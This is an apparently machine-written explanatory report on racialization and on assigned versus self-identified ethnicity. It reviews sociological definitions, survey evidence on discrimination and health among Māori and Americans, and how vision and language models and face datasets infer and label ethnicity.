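# Assigned and self-identified ethnicity in vision and language models: does racialization explain when demographic inference harms people?

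## What is racialization, and how does assigned ethnicity differ from self-identified ethnicity?

Racialization is the process by which people come to see and treat others as members of a race. Sociologists use the word for what people and institutions do, including neighbours, employers, immigration committees and census offices. Models trained on images and text now do something that looks similar when they estimate a person's ethnicity from a face, a name or a way of writing. Usually nobody asks the person, and the estimate can differ from what the person would have said. Whether racialization explains the harm that such estimates do, or only gives it a name, depends on what the word covers and on what it would mean to get somebody's ethnicity right.

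*The multiple dimensions of race*, by the sociologist Wendy Roth (2016), opens with Salvador, a restaurant worker in New York whose race can be described in several ways. He identifies his race as Puerto Rican. He has dark skin and Indigenous features, and some Americans see him as Black, but he believes that Americans see him as Hispanic because of his accent and name. On the census he ticks White, since no option fits him and in Puerto Rico his mixed ancestry let him think of himself as closer to White than to Black. *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, reprints the case for population health researchers, who often have only a column headed "race" to work with. It also reviews published studies in the field, and the great majority gave too little information for a reader to tell which of these descriptions the column would have held for Salvador.

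None of the four classifications is a mistake, including Salvador's census answer and the judgment of Americans who see him as Black. Roth argues that "race" refers to several correlated but distinct variables, and that researchers' choice among them can change how much inequality they find.

### The dimensions of race

Roth distinguishes racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype and racial ancestry. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, brought this list into computer science, along with the usual way of measuring each item. They left out ancestry because geneticists and others object to using "race" for it. The table gives their version, with Salvador's answers.

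| Dimension | What it records | Usual measure | Salvador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | A person's own sense of belonging, with no preset options | An open question | Puerto Rican |
| Racial self-classification | The box a person ticks on a form | A closed question with a list | White |
| Observed race, from appearance | The race others take a person to be at sight | An interviewer classifies on first observation | Black, to some Americans |
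| Observed race, from interaction | The race others take a person to be after hearing an accent or a surname | An interviewer classifies after a conversation | Not recorded |
| Reflected race | The race a person believes others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Hispanic |
| Phenotype | Appearance itself | Ratings of skin colour, hair texture, eye colour and so on | Dark skin, Indigenous features |

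Self-identified ethnicity is the group or groups a person says they belong to. It covers both racial identity and self-classification, which can differ. Salvador, for example, calls himself Puerto Rican in his own words but White when he has to choose from a list. Answers collected through forms therefore depend partly on the options the designers offered. Smith and colleagues suspect that some people leave such questions blank because they do not see themselves on the list. Hanna and colleagues recount that interviewers for the American census decided respondents' race until 1960, when respondents began to answer for themselves. A series of census figures that spans 1960 therefore changes from assigned to self-identified ethnicity.

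Assigned ethnicity is the group in which an observer, human or machine, places a person. It varies with the observer, so it is fully specified only when the observer is named. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* (Schmeißer, 2026) uses linked administrative records on 330,000 Brazilian workers and finds that the employer's classification differs from the worker's own in over 20 percent of cases. Employers also disagree with one another about the same worker. In *Shades of Race* (2016), observers sorted photographs of American daters into racial categories, and the share of photographs in each category changed with the observer's gender and race.

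Reflected ethnicity is the group in which a person believes others usually place them. Jones, Truman and colleagues, in *Using "Socially Assigned Race" to Probe White Advantages in Health Status*, asked people "How do other people usually classify you in this country?" and called the answer socially assigned race. The name is slightly misleading, because the answer is the respondent's belief about how others classify them. People may well be good judges of how strangers see them after a lifetime of practice, but they can be wrong. Salvador thinks Americans see him as Hispanic, but some see him as Black. Such errors matter when researchers use the question to test whether mistreatment varies with how others classify people.

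Observers who classify someone by sight have to rely on phenotype. Hanna and colleagues note in passing that for a computer vision system, phenotype is more or less indistinguishable from observed race, because the system has only the image.

Sources disagree on whether the groups they describe are races or ethnicities. A 1977 US federal directive listed Hispanics as one of five groups, alongside Blacks and Whites, and its 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity rather than a race. Police and court records did not necessarily adopt this change. The Broward County, Florida, file behind the best-known dispute about bias in criminal risk scores still lists Hispanic as a race, and the journalist who worked on it told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified anyone. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses Hispanic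 as a category for sorting pictures by eye, while acknowledging that it is a category of linguistic origin to which people of any appearance can belong. Ontario's human rights commission, the OHRC, explains race through accent, name, clothing, diet and beliefs, which most people would call ethnicity. Below, "ethnicity" is the general word for the label, whatever list it comes from. "Race" is used where a source counts by race, or when discussing the belief that the label marks an inherited kind of person.

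### Definitions of racialization

Keywords' *Racialization*, an entry in a reference work for American and cultural studies, credits the term's spread mostly to Michael Omi and Howard Winant, who wrote *Racial Formation in the United States*. They use it to mean "the extension of racial meaning" to a relationship, practice or group that had none before, and stress that this happens at particular times and places. For example, Americans of northern European descent saw the southern and eastern European immigrants who came to the United States between 1880 and 1924 as dark or at least swarthy, and accepted them as fully white only after the Second World War.

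That example is in *Racialization and racialization research* (Gans, 2016). Herbert Gans, a sociologist at Columbia, also observes that the definition leaves out the first extension of racial meaning, when others assign each of us to a race after birth. In common usage, only later extensions count. This omission makes the term awkward to apply to software. A program that labels an American's photograph "Black" does not give racial meaning to someone who lacked it, so on a literal reading of Omi and Winant, most demographic inference is not racialization.

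Gans prefers to study racialization as a process whose participants include those who racialize, those who are racialized, and the politicians, employers and agencies that profit. He attributes the process mainly to a perceived threat and notes that it can be reversed, as it was for the Italians and Poles. He sorts its effects by severity, from stigma such as name-calling, through exclusion such as segregation and eviction, to punishment, with lynching the most severe. He holds that these effects generally do more harm than the process itself, though he offers no data for this and presents many of his claims as hypotheses. If he is right, that affects what one should count as the harm of a label.

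In *Racialization*, the philosopher Adam Hochman defines racialization as the process through which people come to understand a group as a major biological entity and a human lineage, formed by reproductive isolation, in which membership passes by biological descent. He identifies six elements in Immanuel Kant's account of race, the first stable scientific definition, and keeps the four that are older than Kant. Hochman's definition depends on what people believe about a group because use of the word "race" is a poor test. Writers once applied the word to lineages of bishops and kings, though kings were never a racialized group. Many Americans have treated "Muslim" as a matter of ancestry since 2001, though hardly anyone speaks of a Muslim race. Under Hochman's definition, the first case of racialization may be fifteenth-century Spain, where the purity of blood statutes treated being Jewish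 or Moorish as an inherited trait that conversion could not change.

Hochman thinks that races do not exist, only racialized groups, which people mistake for races. He therefore objects when Omi and Winant use "racialization" and "racial formation" interchangeably, because racial formation is supposed to produce real races. An individual is racialized when others take them to be a member of a race, and that depends on where and when they live. In an example Hochman borrows from Michael Root, some men who are black in New Orleans today would have been "octoroons" there in an earlier period and would be white in Brazil.

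Hochman deliberately leaves stereotypes and ranking out of this definition. He considers some work both racializing and anti-racist, such as philosophy of biology that defends a non-hierarchical notion of biological race, and medical research that treats racial groups as biological populations in order to help them. He has also argued against building stereotypes into the definition of race itself. Phila Msimang proposed that a race, in the social sense, is a stereotyped group whose membership people presume to be fixed and heritable. Hochman replied that people with schizophrenia would then qualify as a race, since the public stereotypes them, doubts that many can recover and often blames heredity. The counterexample is a little strained, because thinking that heredity contributes to an illness falls well short of thinking that people with the illness form a lineage.

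Officials in Canada still use a definition of racialization that includes stereotyping. It comes from the Commission on Systemic Racism in the Ontario Criminal Justice System, a public inquiry that reported in 1995. The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) quotes its first sentence in *Part 1* of its policy on racism, which defines racialization as the process by which a society makes races out to be "real, different and unequal", with consequences for its economy, its politics and the way its members live together. The inquiry divided this process into four steps. People select some human characteristics as signs of racial difference, sort one another by those signs, attribute personality, behaviour and social traits to the people in each group, and then act as if the groups reflected important differences between people.

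The choice of which traits mark race is arbitrary, though people stop noticing this. Hair texture and skin colour count, while foot size and eye colour do not. One of the commission's examples, a minute from a Canadian committee that ruled on immigration applications in 1951, shows several steps of racialization. The committee judged from a woman's photograph that she had "characteristics of the negroid group", then concluded that her Black ancestry came from a single great-grandmother and admitted her.

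The committee's case probably fits Hochman's definition too, since the committee cared about descent. But a case can meet one definition without meeting the other. An employer who hears a foreign accent, decides that the speaker must be unreliable and rejects the application has gone through all four of the commission's steps, possibly without any belief about biological lineages. A doctor who thinks of her Black patients as a biological population has racialized them in Hochman's sense, but she may have no opinion about their character and may treat them very well.

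The commission's version is more useful for a question about harm because it includes the points where harm could happen. But if unequal treatment is part of what racialization means, then "racialization harms people" is true by definition, and no survey or experiment could count against it. Hochman's version leaves open whether racialization harms people. It is sensible to use the word broadly, for the process by which others come to see people as members of a race and treat them accordingly, and to specify which step is meant when the difference matters.

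### Self-racialization, and labels that are correct

People also racialize themselves. Hochman, following the sociologist Steve Garner, notes that subordinate groups often adopt the idea that they are a race, and take pride in it, to defend themselves collectively, while dominant groups do so to justify their position. Gans is interested in dominant groups, specifically white Americans who discover that they are a race while racializing others. He also thinks "self-racialization" is a poor name, since no individual chooses it and the children of a racialized group grow into it.

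Racialization partly shapes how people identify themselves, so self-identified ethnicity is not simply the truth about a person that outsiders distort. Hanna and colleagues cite studies in which people's own racial identification shifted with their arrest records and class position. Individuals also cannot determine their race alone. Hochman gives the example of Rachel Dolezal, who has no recent African ancestry but presented herself as a Black woman and was accepted as one for a time, until others stopped believing it.

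An assigned label can therefore match a person's own exactly and still be part of racialization. During the Second World War, the Canadian government sent 23,000 Japanese Canadians from the coast of British Columbia to camps in the interior and beyond, and stripped them of their homes, businesses and savings. Officials selected a sign of ethnicity and sorted people by it, by and large without mistaking anyone's ethnicity. The harm came from what they inferred from the label about a person's loyalty, and from what they then did. A more accurate classifier would, if anything, have made things worse, since anyone the sorting missed kept their house. The example shows that accuracy and racialization are separate matters, so measuring one does not measure the other. It does not show that errors are harmless or that people have no right to refuse to state their ethnicity, and rival explanations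 of the harm rest on error, consent or privacy.

### What the word explains

In *Re-thinking Racialization* (2021), the sociologist Deniz Uyan argues that racialization, as Hochman defines it, cannot explain anything. The definition names no agent and no mechanism, so the word itself gets treated as the mechanism. The resulting explanation is circular. Americans are said to regard a group as a race because it was racialized, and the evidence that it was racialized is that Americans regard it as a race. In Uyan's view, a description of how race appears is being used as an explanation of it.

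In his reply, *Further Defense of the Racialization Concept*, Hochman agrees that "they have been racialized" is circular as an explanation, but denies ever offering it as one. He argues that theories explain or predict while concepts pick something out, so a concept should not be faulted for failing as a theory. The answers to how, when, by whom and why people are racialized vary so much between cases that no definition could include them, and he doubts that a general theory of racialization is possible. Researchers have to find the answers case by case. In his own sketch of the Spanish case, some Old Christians racialized converts from the first half of the fifteenth century, through purity of blood statutes and other measures, in order to take power from them.

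Hochman seems right about definitions, and Uyan right about a habit that definitions do not prevent. Hochman himself gives a good example of the habit. Karen Fields and Barbara Fields have pointed out how natural it sounds to say that black Southerners were segregated because of their skin colour, when the reason was white Southerners' racism. Hochman warns that his own term, "racialization," allows the same evasion, since saying that someone was attacked because they were racialized leaves out the attackers. The statement "The model harmed her because it racialized her" has the same form, and though it may be true, it does not yet describe what happened.

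### When a model does the sorting

Demographic inference means estimating a person's ethnicity, gender, age or a similar trait from other data. This report covers two kinds of model. Large language models, which chatbots run on, are trained on text to predict and produce language. Vision-language models take images and text together, and either answer in text or match pictures to captions. Developers train and score models against "ground truth", the labels that count as correct. For ethnicity this term is too strong, because the labels may record what people said about themselves or what someone else judged from their photographs.

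Inference is explicit when a model outputs a person's ethnicity. To find examples of people whom others would perceive as belonging to a given group, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) started with web images whose captions contained words linked to that group. It cropped out each person and kept the crop only if three multimodal models all chose the group that the caption suggested. The resulting labels are assigned ethnicity, because the people pictured did not choose them. The method for text-to-image generators mentioned above uses a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. As a check, two members of the research team labelled the same images, and they disagreed with each other.

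Inference is implicit when a model's answer changes with cues to ethnicity though no ethnicity is stated. Researchers detect it by comparing answers to conversations that differ only in the cue. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), the user in one version hints at a group, for instance by mentioning a dish or a hobby, but never names it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also tests first names and dialect. If the answers differ between versions, the cue caused the difference. A model can make implicit inferences without making explicit ones. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) report in *Reading Between the Prompts* that some models avoid naming a user's group when the user asks directly, "What is my race?" A request for books or films about people from the user's background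 can reveal an assumption that the direct question does not.

Of the commission's four steps, explicit inference openly performs the sorting and may stop there. Implicit inference is harder to match to the steps. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025), models that had to guess people's occupations from pictures linked a turban with "Farmer". That looks like attribution, with the sorting either hidden inside the model or possibly absent, if a model can go straight from the turban to the job without inferring an ethnicity. With people this is rarely unclear, because we can usually ask them what ethnicity they thought someone was.

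Identifying who does the racializing is no simpler. Caption writers, annotators, the company that chose the categories, the user who typed the question and the employer who acts on the answer each do part of what a single landlord or immigration officer used to do alone. A model may select and sort while a person attributes and acts, or the model may do everything up to the last step. Explaining a harm by racialization therefore means saying which step produces it and who or what carries out that step. Surveys of people and experiments on models can check both.

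## Among people, does mistreatment follow how they identify or how others classify them?

A landlord who turns a tenant away over ethnicity acts on the ethnicity he perceives, which may differ from the one the tenant identifies with. If mistreatment generally works this way, people who identify alike but whom strangers classify differently should experience different amounts of it. Researchers can test this only among people whose assigned and self-identified ethnicity differ, who make up almost none of some groups and about half of others.

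### Whose labels disagree

*Double-Checking the Race Box* (Saperstein 2006) compared the race that respondents to the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, reported with the race that observers recorded for them. The two matched for over 97 percent of people who called themselves Black or White, but for only half of those who called themselves something else. The two measures also gave substantively different results on income inequality, because people whose labels don't match differ from those whose labels do in education, immigrant generation and other characteristics.

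*Shades of Race*, by the sociologist Cynthia Feliciano, compares how online daters identified with how strangers classified them from photographs. Feliciano sampled 4,676 profiles posted on Match.com in 2011 by people near Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta and New York who had ticked White, Black or Latino, alone or with other boxes. At least seven students from a pool of 29 guessed each dater's race, and a guess counted as the observed race if 60 percent of them shared it. The observed race matched the identity of 98 percent of daters who identified only as Black, 93 percent of those who identified only as White, and a little over 80 percent of Latinos. The students usually placed daters who had ticked two boxes in only one of those groups. They classified 59 percent of those who identified as Black and White as simply Black. Of those who identified as White and Latino, they classified 48 percent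 as Latino and 22 percent as White.

Skin colour affected the students' classifications more than hair or lips did, and nose shape made no difference. The students rated skin colour from 1 to 10 against a chart of hands. In Feliciano's model, dark skin, compared with light, raised the probability of a Black classification by 76 percentage points. Medium skin lowered the probability of a White classification by 34 points and raised that of a Latino one by 24. People with light skin, full lips and braided or kinky hair had a zero probability of being classified as White in the model, and a 74 percent probability of being among the mixed, other or disputed cases. The effect of skin colour may be somewhat inflated, since the same students rated skin and race, and someone who has decided that a dater is Black may pick a darker hand. However, Feliciano's coarse grouping of skin tones into three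 bands would tend to understate the effect.

The students' race and gender made little difference to whom they saw as Black. Women classified more daters as White and fewer as Latino than men did. Black students saw fewer daters as White, and panels with more Black students disagreed more. Feliciano had expected White and Latino observers to classify more daters as members of their own groups, but found no sign of this. Her estimate that an all-male panel would see a dater as Latino with probability 0.45, compared with 0.20 for an all-female panel, deserves little weight. She had only five male students, and at least seven students viewed each profile, so no panel was all male.

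People's accounts of how others see them show a similar pattern. Jones and colleagues analysed 34,775 Americans' answers to a 2004 federal telephone survey in seven states and the District of Columbia.

| Self-identified group | Say others usually place them in the same group | Say others usually see them as White |
|---|---|---|
| White | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Black | 96.3% | 0.4% |
| Asian | 77.0% | Not reported |
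| Hispanic | 63.0% | 26.8% |
| American Indian | 35.9% | 47.6% |
| More than one race | No such answer on offer | 59.5% |

Only 28 of the 5,246 Black respondents said that others usually took them for White, too few for Jones and colleagues to analyse. They suggest that some people of African descent whom others see as White have chosen to pass as White altogether, and so would not have told the interviewer that they were Black. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing about Black Americans with this method, but they can use it to study Latinos, American Indians, people of mixed background and, in New Zealand, Māori.

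### Māori whom others see as European

Māori are New Zealand's Indigenous people, and more than two in five Māori in the country's 2006/07 health survey also identified as European. *The relationship between socially-assigned ethnicity, health and experience of racial discrimination* (Harris, Cormack and Stanley, 2013) uses that survey's face-to-face interviews with 3,160 adults who identified as Māori, either alone or with another group. Interviewers first asked people which ethnic groups they belonged to, and later asked, "How do other people usually classify you in New Zealand?" Both questions had the same list of answers, and respondents could name several groups each time.

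Official statistics group together the 1,351 people who identified as both Māori and European. But 47 percent of them said that others usually classified them as European only, 32 percent said Māori only, and 15 percent said both, which matched their own answer. Among the 1,660 who identified as Māori only, 80 percent said that others classified them the same way, and 7 percent said that others took them for European. These answers record reflected ethnicity, or how people believe others classify them, as do most of the data on this question.

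Harris and colleagues then compared the 771 people who said others saw them as European only with the remaining 2,389. Interviewers had asked whether, because of their ethnicity, they had ever been verbally or physically attacked, or treated unfairly by a health professional, at work or when looking for work, or when renting or buying a home. Among those seen as European only, 22 percent reported at least one of these experiences, against 32 percent of the others. The odds of reporting one (the share who did divided by the share who did not) were about 0.28 and 0.48. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of just under 0.6, where 1 would mean no difference. After adjusting for age, sex, education and living standards, Harris and colleagues put the ratio at 0.58, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.44 to 0.78.

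The relative gap was widest in housing and work. About 2 percent of those seen as European reported unfair treatment over housing, compared with 8 percent of the others. The figures were 2 and 7 percent for work, and 18 and 24 percent for verbal attacks. We would expect this pattern if the harm came from landlords and employers who judge applicants at first meeting. But poorer people probably deal with landlords more often, and Harris and colleagues adjusted for living standards only in the combined measure.

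Those seen as European also had higher odds of calling their health very good or excellent (odds ratio 1.39, adjusted for age and sex). The ratio fell to 1.28 after adjusting for education, to 1.15 after adding living standards and deprivation, and to 1.11 after adding experience of discrimination, by which point it was no longer statistically distinguishable from 1. Most of the fall came from education and living standards. When Harris and colleagues entered discrimination straight after age and sex, the ratio fell only to 1.33. The difference in psychological distress disappeared once they had adjusted for all these factors.

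Harris and colleagues also added to each model whether a person identified as European as well as Māori. This made no difference to health or reported discrimination once the model included how others classified the person. Older New Zealand research had found that people who identify only as Māori are poorer and less healthy than those who identify as both Māori and European, and some explained the difference by culture or strength of identity. Harris and colleagues suggest that those comparisons partly reflected how people look to others.

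However, the link between being seen as European and reporting less discrimination seems to depend on how people identify. People who identified as both Māori and European had about half the odds of reporting discrimination if others saw them as European (odds ratio 0.49). For people who identified as Māori but not European, the odds were about the same however others saw them (1.07). Only about 120 people in this second group were seen as European, and the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 1.88, so the data don't rule out a sizeable protective effect. Still, the difference between the two groups is larger than chance would readily produce. Perhaps people who identify only as Māori make this known after a first impression, through their name or the company they keep, but the survey didn't test this explanation.

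*Investigating the Relationship between Socially-Assigned Ethnicity, Racial Discrimination and Health Advantage* (Cormack, Harris and Stanley, 2013), a companion analysis of all 12,488 adults in the survey, tests the question more directly because it includes Europeans. It sorts respondents into four groups by crossing self-identified and socially assigned ethnicity. "Minority" here includes anyone who named a minority group, even alongside European.

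| Identifies as | Others usually see | People | Ever reported discrimination | Odds ratio for discrimination | Odds ratio for very good or excellent health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European only | European only | 6,708 | 13% | 1 | 1 |
| Minority | European only | 893 | 23% | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| European only | Minority | 165 | 24% | 1.88 | 0.57 |
| Minority | Minority | 4,722 | 31% | 2.49 | 0.56 |

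The discrimination ratios are adjusted for age, sex, education and living standards, and the health ratios for age and sex only. Minority identifiers whom others see as European report clearly more discrimination than Europeans do, so classification by others does not explain all of the difference. People "usually" seen as European may sometimes be recognized as minority because of a surname or a relative, and a person with Māori family may take personally the abuse of Māori that strangers voice when they think they are among Europeans. The 165 people who identify as European but say others see them as a minority are too few to support a firm conclusion, though their health results look just like those of people who are minority on both counts. Together, the two New Zealand papers suggest that classification by others plays a fairly strong role, and that a smaller part of the difference is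 associated with identity or with something identity indicates.

### American results on health and care

Jones and colleagues asked whether people in the same self-identified group had better health if others saw them as White. Among Hispanic respondents, the share with very good or excellent health was 8.7 percentage points higher for those seen as White than for those seen as Hispanic. The corresponding gap for American Indians was 15.4 points. Among people of more than one race, the share was 23.6 points higher for those seen as White than for those seen as Black. All three figures are adjusted for age, education and the language of the interview. None of the three groups seen as White differed significantly from people who both identified as White and were seen that way. This is weak evidence of equal health for American Indians, because their estimate was still 5.8 points lower and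 rested on 146 people.

Jones and colleagues adjusted for education but not for income, which 13.7 percent of respondents had not reported. The Māori health gap shrank once the model included living standards, so these gaps would probably shrink too if income were included, but these data can't show by how much.

Self-rated health is only an indirect measure of mistreatment. *Socially-Assigned Race, Healthcare Discrimination and Preventive Healthcare Services* (MacIntosh, Desai and colleagues, 2013) uses a more direct one from the same 2004 survey, in which respondents reported whether their experiences when seeking care over the past year were worse than those of people of other races. Among people who identified with a minority, 8.9 percent of those whom others also saw as a minority said yes, against 5.0 percent of those whom others saw as White. Among people aged 65 and over, about 73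 percent of minority respondents seen as White had had a flu vaccine in the past year, almost the same as White respondents, compared with 56 percent of minority respondents seen as a minority. After adjustment for income, insurance and other factors, the odds ratio for vaccination between the two minority groups was still 1.83.

Cancer screening did not follow this pattern. Minority respondents had the same odds of screening however others saw them, and White women were less likely to have had breast or cervical screening than women who both identified as minority and were seen as minority. It is also unclear whom these results describe. MacIntosh and colleagues report that 98.5 percent of the minority respondents seen as White were Hispanic, but Jones and colleagues' counts from the same survey put the figure at 404 of roughly 930, or about 43 percent. If the lower figure is right, the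 vaccination result combines several groups with different histories.

### Where the pattern breaks down

White, Lawrence and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-assigned race and health*, searched the literature up to September 2019 and found 18 articles, twelve from the United States and four from New Zealand. Of the seven on self-rated health, five reported an advantage for people seen as White or European, at least for some respondents, and two found no link. Of the seven on mental health, five found that people seen as a minority did worse, and one found no link. In the seventh, people who identified as White but whom interviewers had recorded as Black had fewer depressive symptoms than people who were Black on both measures, so identity evidently mattered to some degree in that study.

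The evidence is narrower than the tally suggests, because 11 of the 18 articles draw on only four surveys: the American telephone survey that Jones and colleagues used, the New Zealand Health Survey, a 2011 poll of Latinos, and a study that followed American adolescents into adulthood. White and colleagues did not grade the articles' quality, which is normal for a review meant to map a field.

Studies that found no link suggest how the harm might reach people. A brief from the State of Michigan (2010) examined the same questions using data from Michigan and Wisconsin. It found no better health among minority respondents whom others saw as White, and self-identified race predicted health better than classification by others did. The brief offers segregation as an explanation. In Detroit or Milwaukee, much of the advantage of being White comes from how city planning, environmental policy and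 transport affect neighbourhoods, and a light-skinned resident of a neglected district gets the same roads and air as everyone else there. If that is right, some of the harm doesn't depend on how anyone classifies an individual's face. Vargas, Sanchez and Kinlock studied 1,200 Latinos and found no relationship between health and classification by others across the whole sample, but one appeared when they took citizenship, birthplace and national origin into account.

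Since the review, *Socially Assigned Race and the Health of Racialized Women and Their Infants* (Abuelezam, Cuevas and colleagues, 2022) has used birth certificates, which do not depend on a mother's mood or memory. Among 5,728 women who gave birth in Massachusetts, those who said others saw them as nonwhite had higher odds of having a baby under 2,500 grams (odds ratio 1.66), although they smoked and drank much less. Adjusting for stress over racial treatment did not change the odds ratio. The study cannot show whether the difference follows assigned or self-identified race. Only 6 percent of the women seen as nonwhite identified as White, so comparing the women by self-identification would have given much the same result.

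*Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* (Zajdel, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) analysed interviews with 23,010 people in American state and federal prisons. Those who thought others would describe them as Latino reported fewer chronic illnesses and less distress than those who thought others would describe them as White, even after allowing for self-identification. Identifying as Latino had no significant association with these outcomes once the model included how prisoners thought others saw them. So for Latinos, classification by others was again the better predictor, but in prison looking White was not an advantage. Zajdel and colleagues point out that prisons take in a smaller and probably less healthy share of the White population, and that living conditions inside are more uniform. For Asian and multiracial prisoners, self-identification was still associated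 with health. Thirty percent of all prisoners reported a mismatch between the two labels, which was associated with slightly worse health whatever their race and may itself be harmful.

Prisons also give the assigned label official force. Staff sort people by race at intake, and their category prevails when a prisoner disagrees. In some prisons, even a request for a hygiene kit goes through a representative of the prisoner's racial group. The survey did not record the category staff assigned, so nobody has compared it with the prisoners' health.

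### Which comes first

Everything above that relies on the question "How do other people usually classify you?" shares its weaknesses. Cormack and colleagues cite American interviews that tested the wording. Most people understood that the question was about others' perceptions, but when the researchers talked through the answers, they found that people had been describing their own identity. Where that happens, assigned and self-identified ethnicity look more alike than they are, and a survey will tend to understate any effect of classification.

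Other errors tend to make the result look stronger. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that experiencing discrimination may convince people that others see them as non-European. The New Zealand interviewers also introduced the question as one about "reactions to your ethnicity", which invites people to think of bad experiences just before they answer. Respondents must also guess at other people's motives. A Māori tenant who believes the landlord saw a European has little reason to put a refusal down to ethnicity, while one who believes the landlord saw a Māori has good reason to suspect it. Two tenants who were treated identically could therefore report different amounts of discrimination.

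Interviewers' classifications avoid this problem, and about a third of the articles that White and colleagues reviewed used them. One article found that the interviewer's label predicted racial differences in breast examinations and blood pressure checks better than the woman's own label did. But each classification is one stranger's judgment, and in the study of American adolescents, interviewers recorded race at the end, after hearing the respondents' answers. Records made by employers or doctors, like the Brazilian employment files in Schmeißer's study, are closer to the measure needed.

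Wealth raises a different difficulty, since some people may be seen as White partly because they are doing well. Saperstein and Penner's *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* followed Americans through two decades of a national survey and found that both how people identified their race and how others classified it changed over time in response to changes in social position. The Māori whom others saw as European were better off, with 10 percent living in the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, compared with 28 percent of other Māori.

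The interpretation of the Māori health gap depends on how much of that wealth came from being seen as European. Harris and colleagues treat living standards as an intermediate step, since being seen as European may lead to better jobs and homes, which lead to better health. If so, adjusting for living standards removes part of the effect, and 1.39 is the better figure. If instead wealth changes how others see people, adjusting is right, and the figure is nearer 1.11. Both probably happen, and interviewing people only once cannot separate the two effects. White and colleagues found that longitudinal research on the question was still missing in 2019.

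The discrimination result holds up better on this point. Its odds ratio went from 0.59 to 0.58 when Harris and colleagues adjusted for education, living standards and deprivation, so differences in wealth do not explain why Māori seen as European report less discrimination. The doubts about self-report still apply. I would not expect them to account for a gap of that size, though the survey cannot rule it out.

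The choice of label therefore matters when measuring inequality. In *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, Williams-Baron and Saperstein compare several measures of self-identification and outside classification on five outcomes in one American survey, and warn that conclusions can differ with the measure. Harris and colleagues would keep both kinds of measure. They think classification by others may be the stronger marker of exposure to racism, but that Māori statistics should be based on self-identification, because Māori hold rights under treaty and as an Indigenous people regardless of how others classify them. Counting only people whom others see as Māori would drop at least 771 of the 3,160 from the figures.

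## Whose judgement does a vision model learn when it labels a face?

A vision model learns to label a person's ethnicity from photographs that are already labelled. If observers chose those labels, the model learns assigned ethnicity, and it becomes more accurate by matching the observers' judgements more closely. Observers labelled most face datasets, and the datasets' makers often did not record who the observers were or how they chose the labels.

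### From photograph to label

The makers of early face databases photographed people in a studio, so they could have asked their sitters how they identified. Later projects needed far more pictures and took them from the web, where they could not ask the people pictured. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined the documentation of 92 image databases that papers on facial analysis had mentioned between 2014 and 2019. In 33 of them, every image is labelled for gender, and in 15 of those, every image is also labelled for race. The makers of six of the 15 explained how they had assigned the race labels, and three of the six also cited a source for their categories. The makers of the other nine did neither.

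The lists of categories vary widely between datasets. The Radboud Faces Database has two, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures, has White, Asian, Black and Indian, which mixes colour with origin. The documentation of MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of celebrity pictures that is no longer available, lists "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" and calls them "all the major races in the world". The people who write the list also decide whom the model will be unable to describe. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, point out that four categories common in this field, Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, leave out Indigenous people of the Americas and anyone of mixed background, and have no obvious place for people from the Middle East or North Africa.

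Twelve workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, classified each face in the 10k US Adult Faces Database. MORPH's creators found 33 people whose photographs, taken from public records, were labelled with more than one race. They gave some of these people the race listed on at least half of their pictures, and settled other cases by looking at the pictures and checking for broad agreement within the team. They used the label "Other" for people whose race they found hard to guess, including some of mixed race. After this cleaning each person had a single label, so a model trained on MORPH cannot learn that earlier record-keepers had disagreed about these 33 people.

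Annotators' backgrounds may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. For *VALID*, Do and Gonzalez-Franco (2023) designed 42 computer-generated characters to represent seven groups, revised them with volunteers from each group, and asked 132 people in 33 countries what race each character was. Participants of every background recognised the Asian, Black and White characters as intended, but generally only participants from the same group recognised the Hispanic, Middle Eastern and Native American ones. Feliciano's White and Latino students showed no such bias towards their own groups, though that is a slightly different question. If the *VALID* result also holds for photographs, the choice of annotators matters most for groups that outsiders already classify inconsistently.

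Finally, training rewards the model for matching the recorded label. For each photograph the model gives every category a probability, and the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the recorded label. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Suppose a woman identifies as both Black and White and the annotators have labelled her Black, as Feliciano's students usually did. The penalty does not depend on how she identifies, so a model that divides its probability evenly between Black and White gets a penalty of 0.69 for her picture, while one that is certain she is Black gets zero.

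A model's accuracy score also depends on who assigned the labels. A model that copied Feliciano's students perfectly would be 100 percent accurate against their labels, but would contradict nearly one in five of the daters who called themselves Latino. When developers report a single accuracy figure without saying where the labels came from, readers cannot tell whether the model matched observers' judgements or how the people in the pictures identified themselves.

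### Four datasets with the same categories

Comparing observers requires a measure of agreement that allows for luck, since two people who labelled photographs at random would still match on some of them. Cohen's kappa is the usual choice for two observers. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the shares of photographs that the two observers placed in each category, then adding up the products. Two observers who used eight categories equally often would match by chance on one photograph in eight, or 0.125, and uneven use usually raises this figure. If chance agreement is 0.15 and the observers matched on 0.70 of the photographs, kappa is 0.55 divided by 0.85, or about 0.65, which means they achieved about 65 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means they always agreed,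 and 0 means they did no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two observers. Neither version measures whether the observers were right, so two people who share a misconception can score 1.

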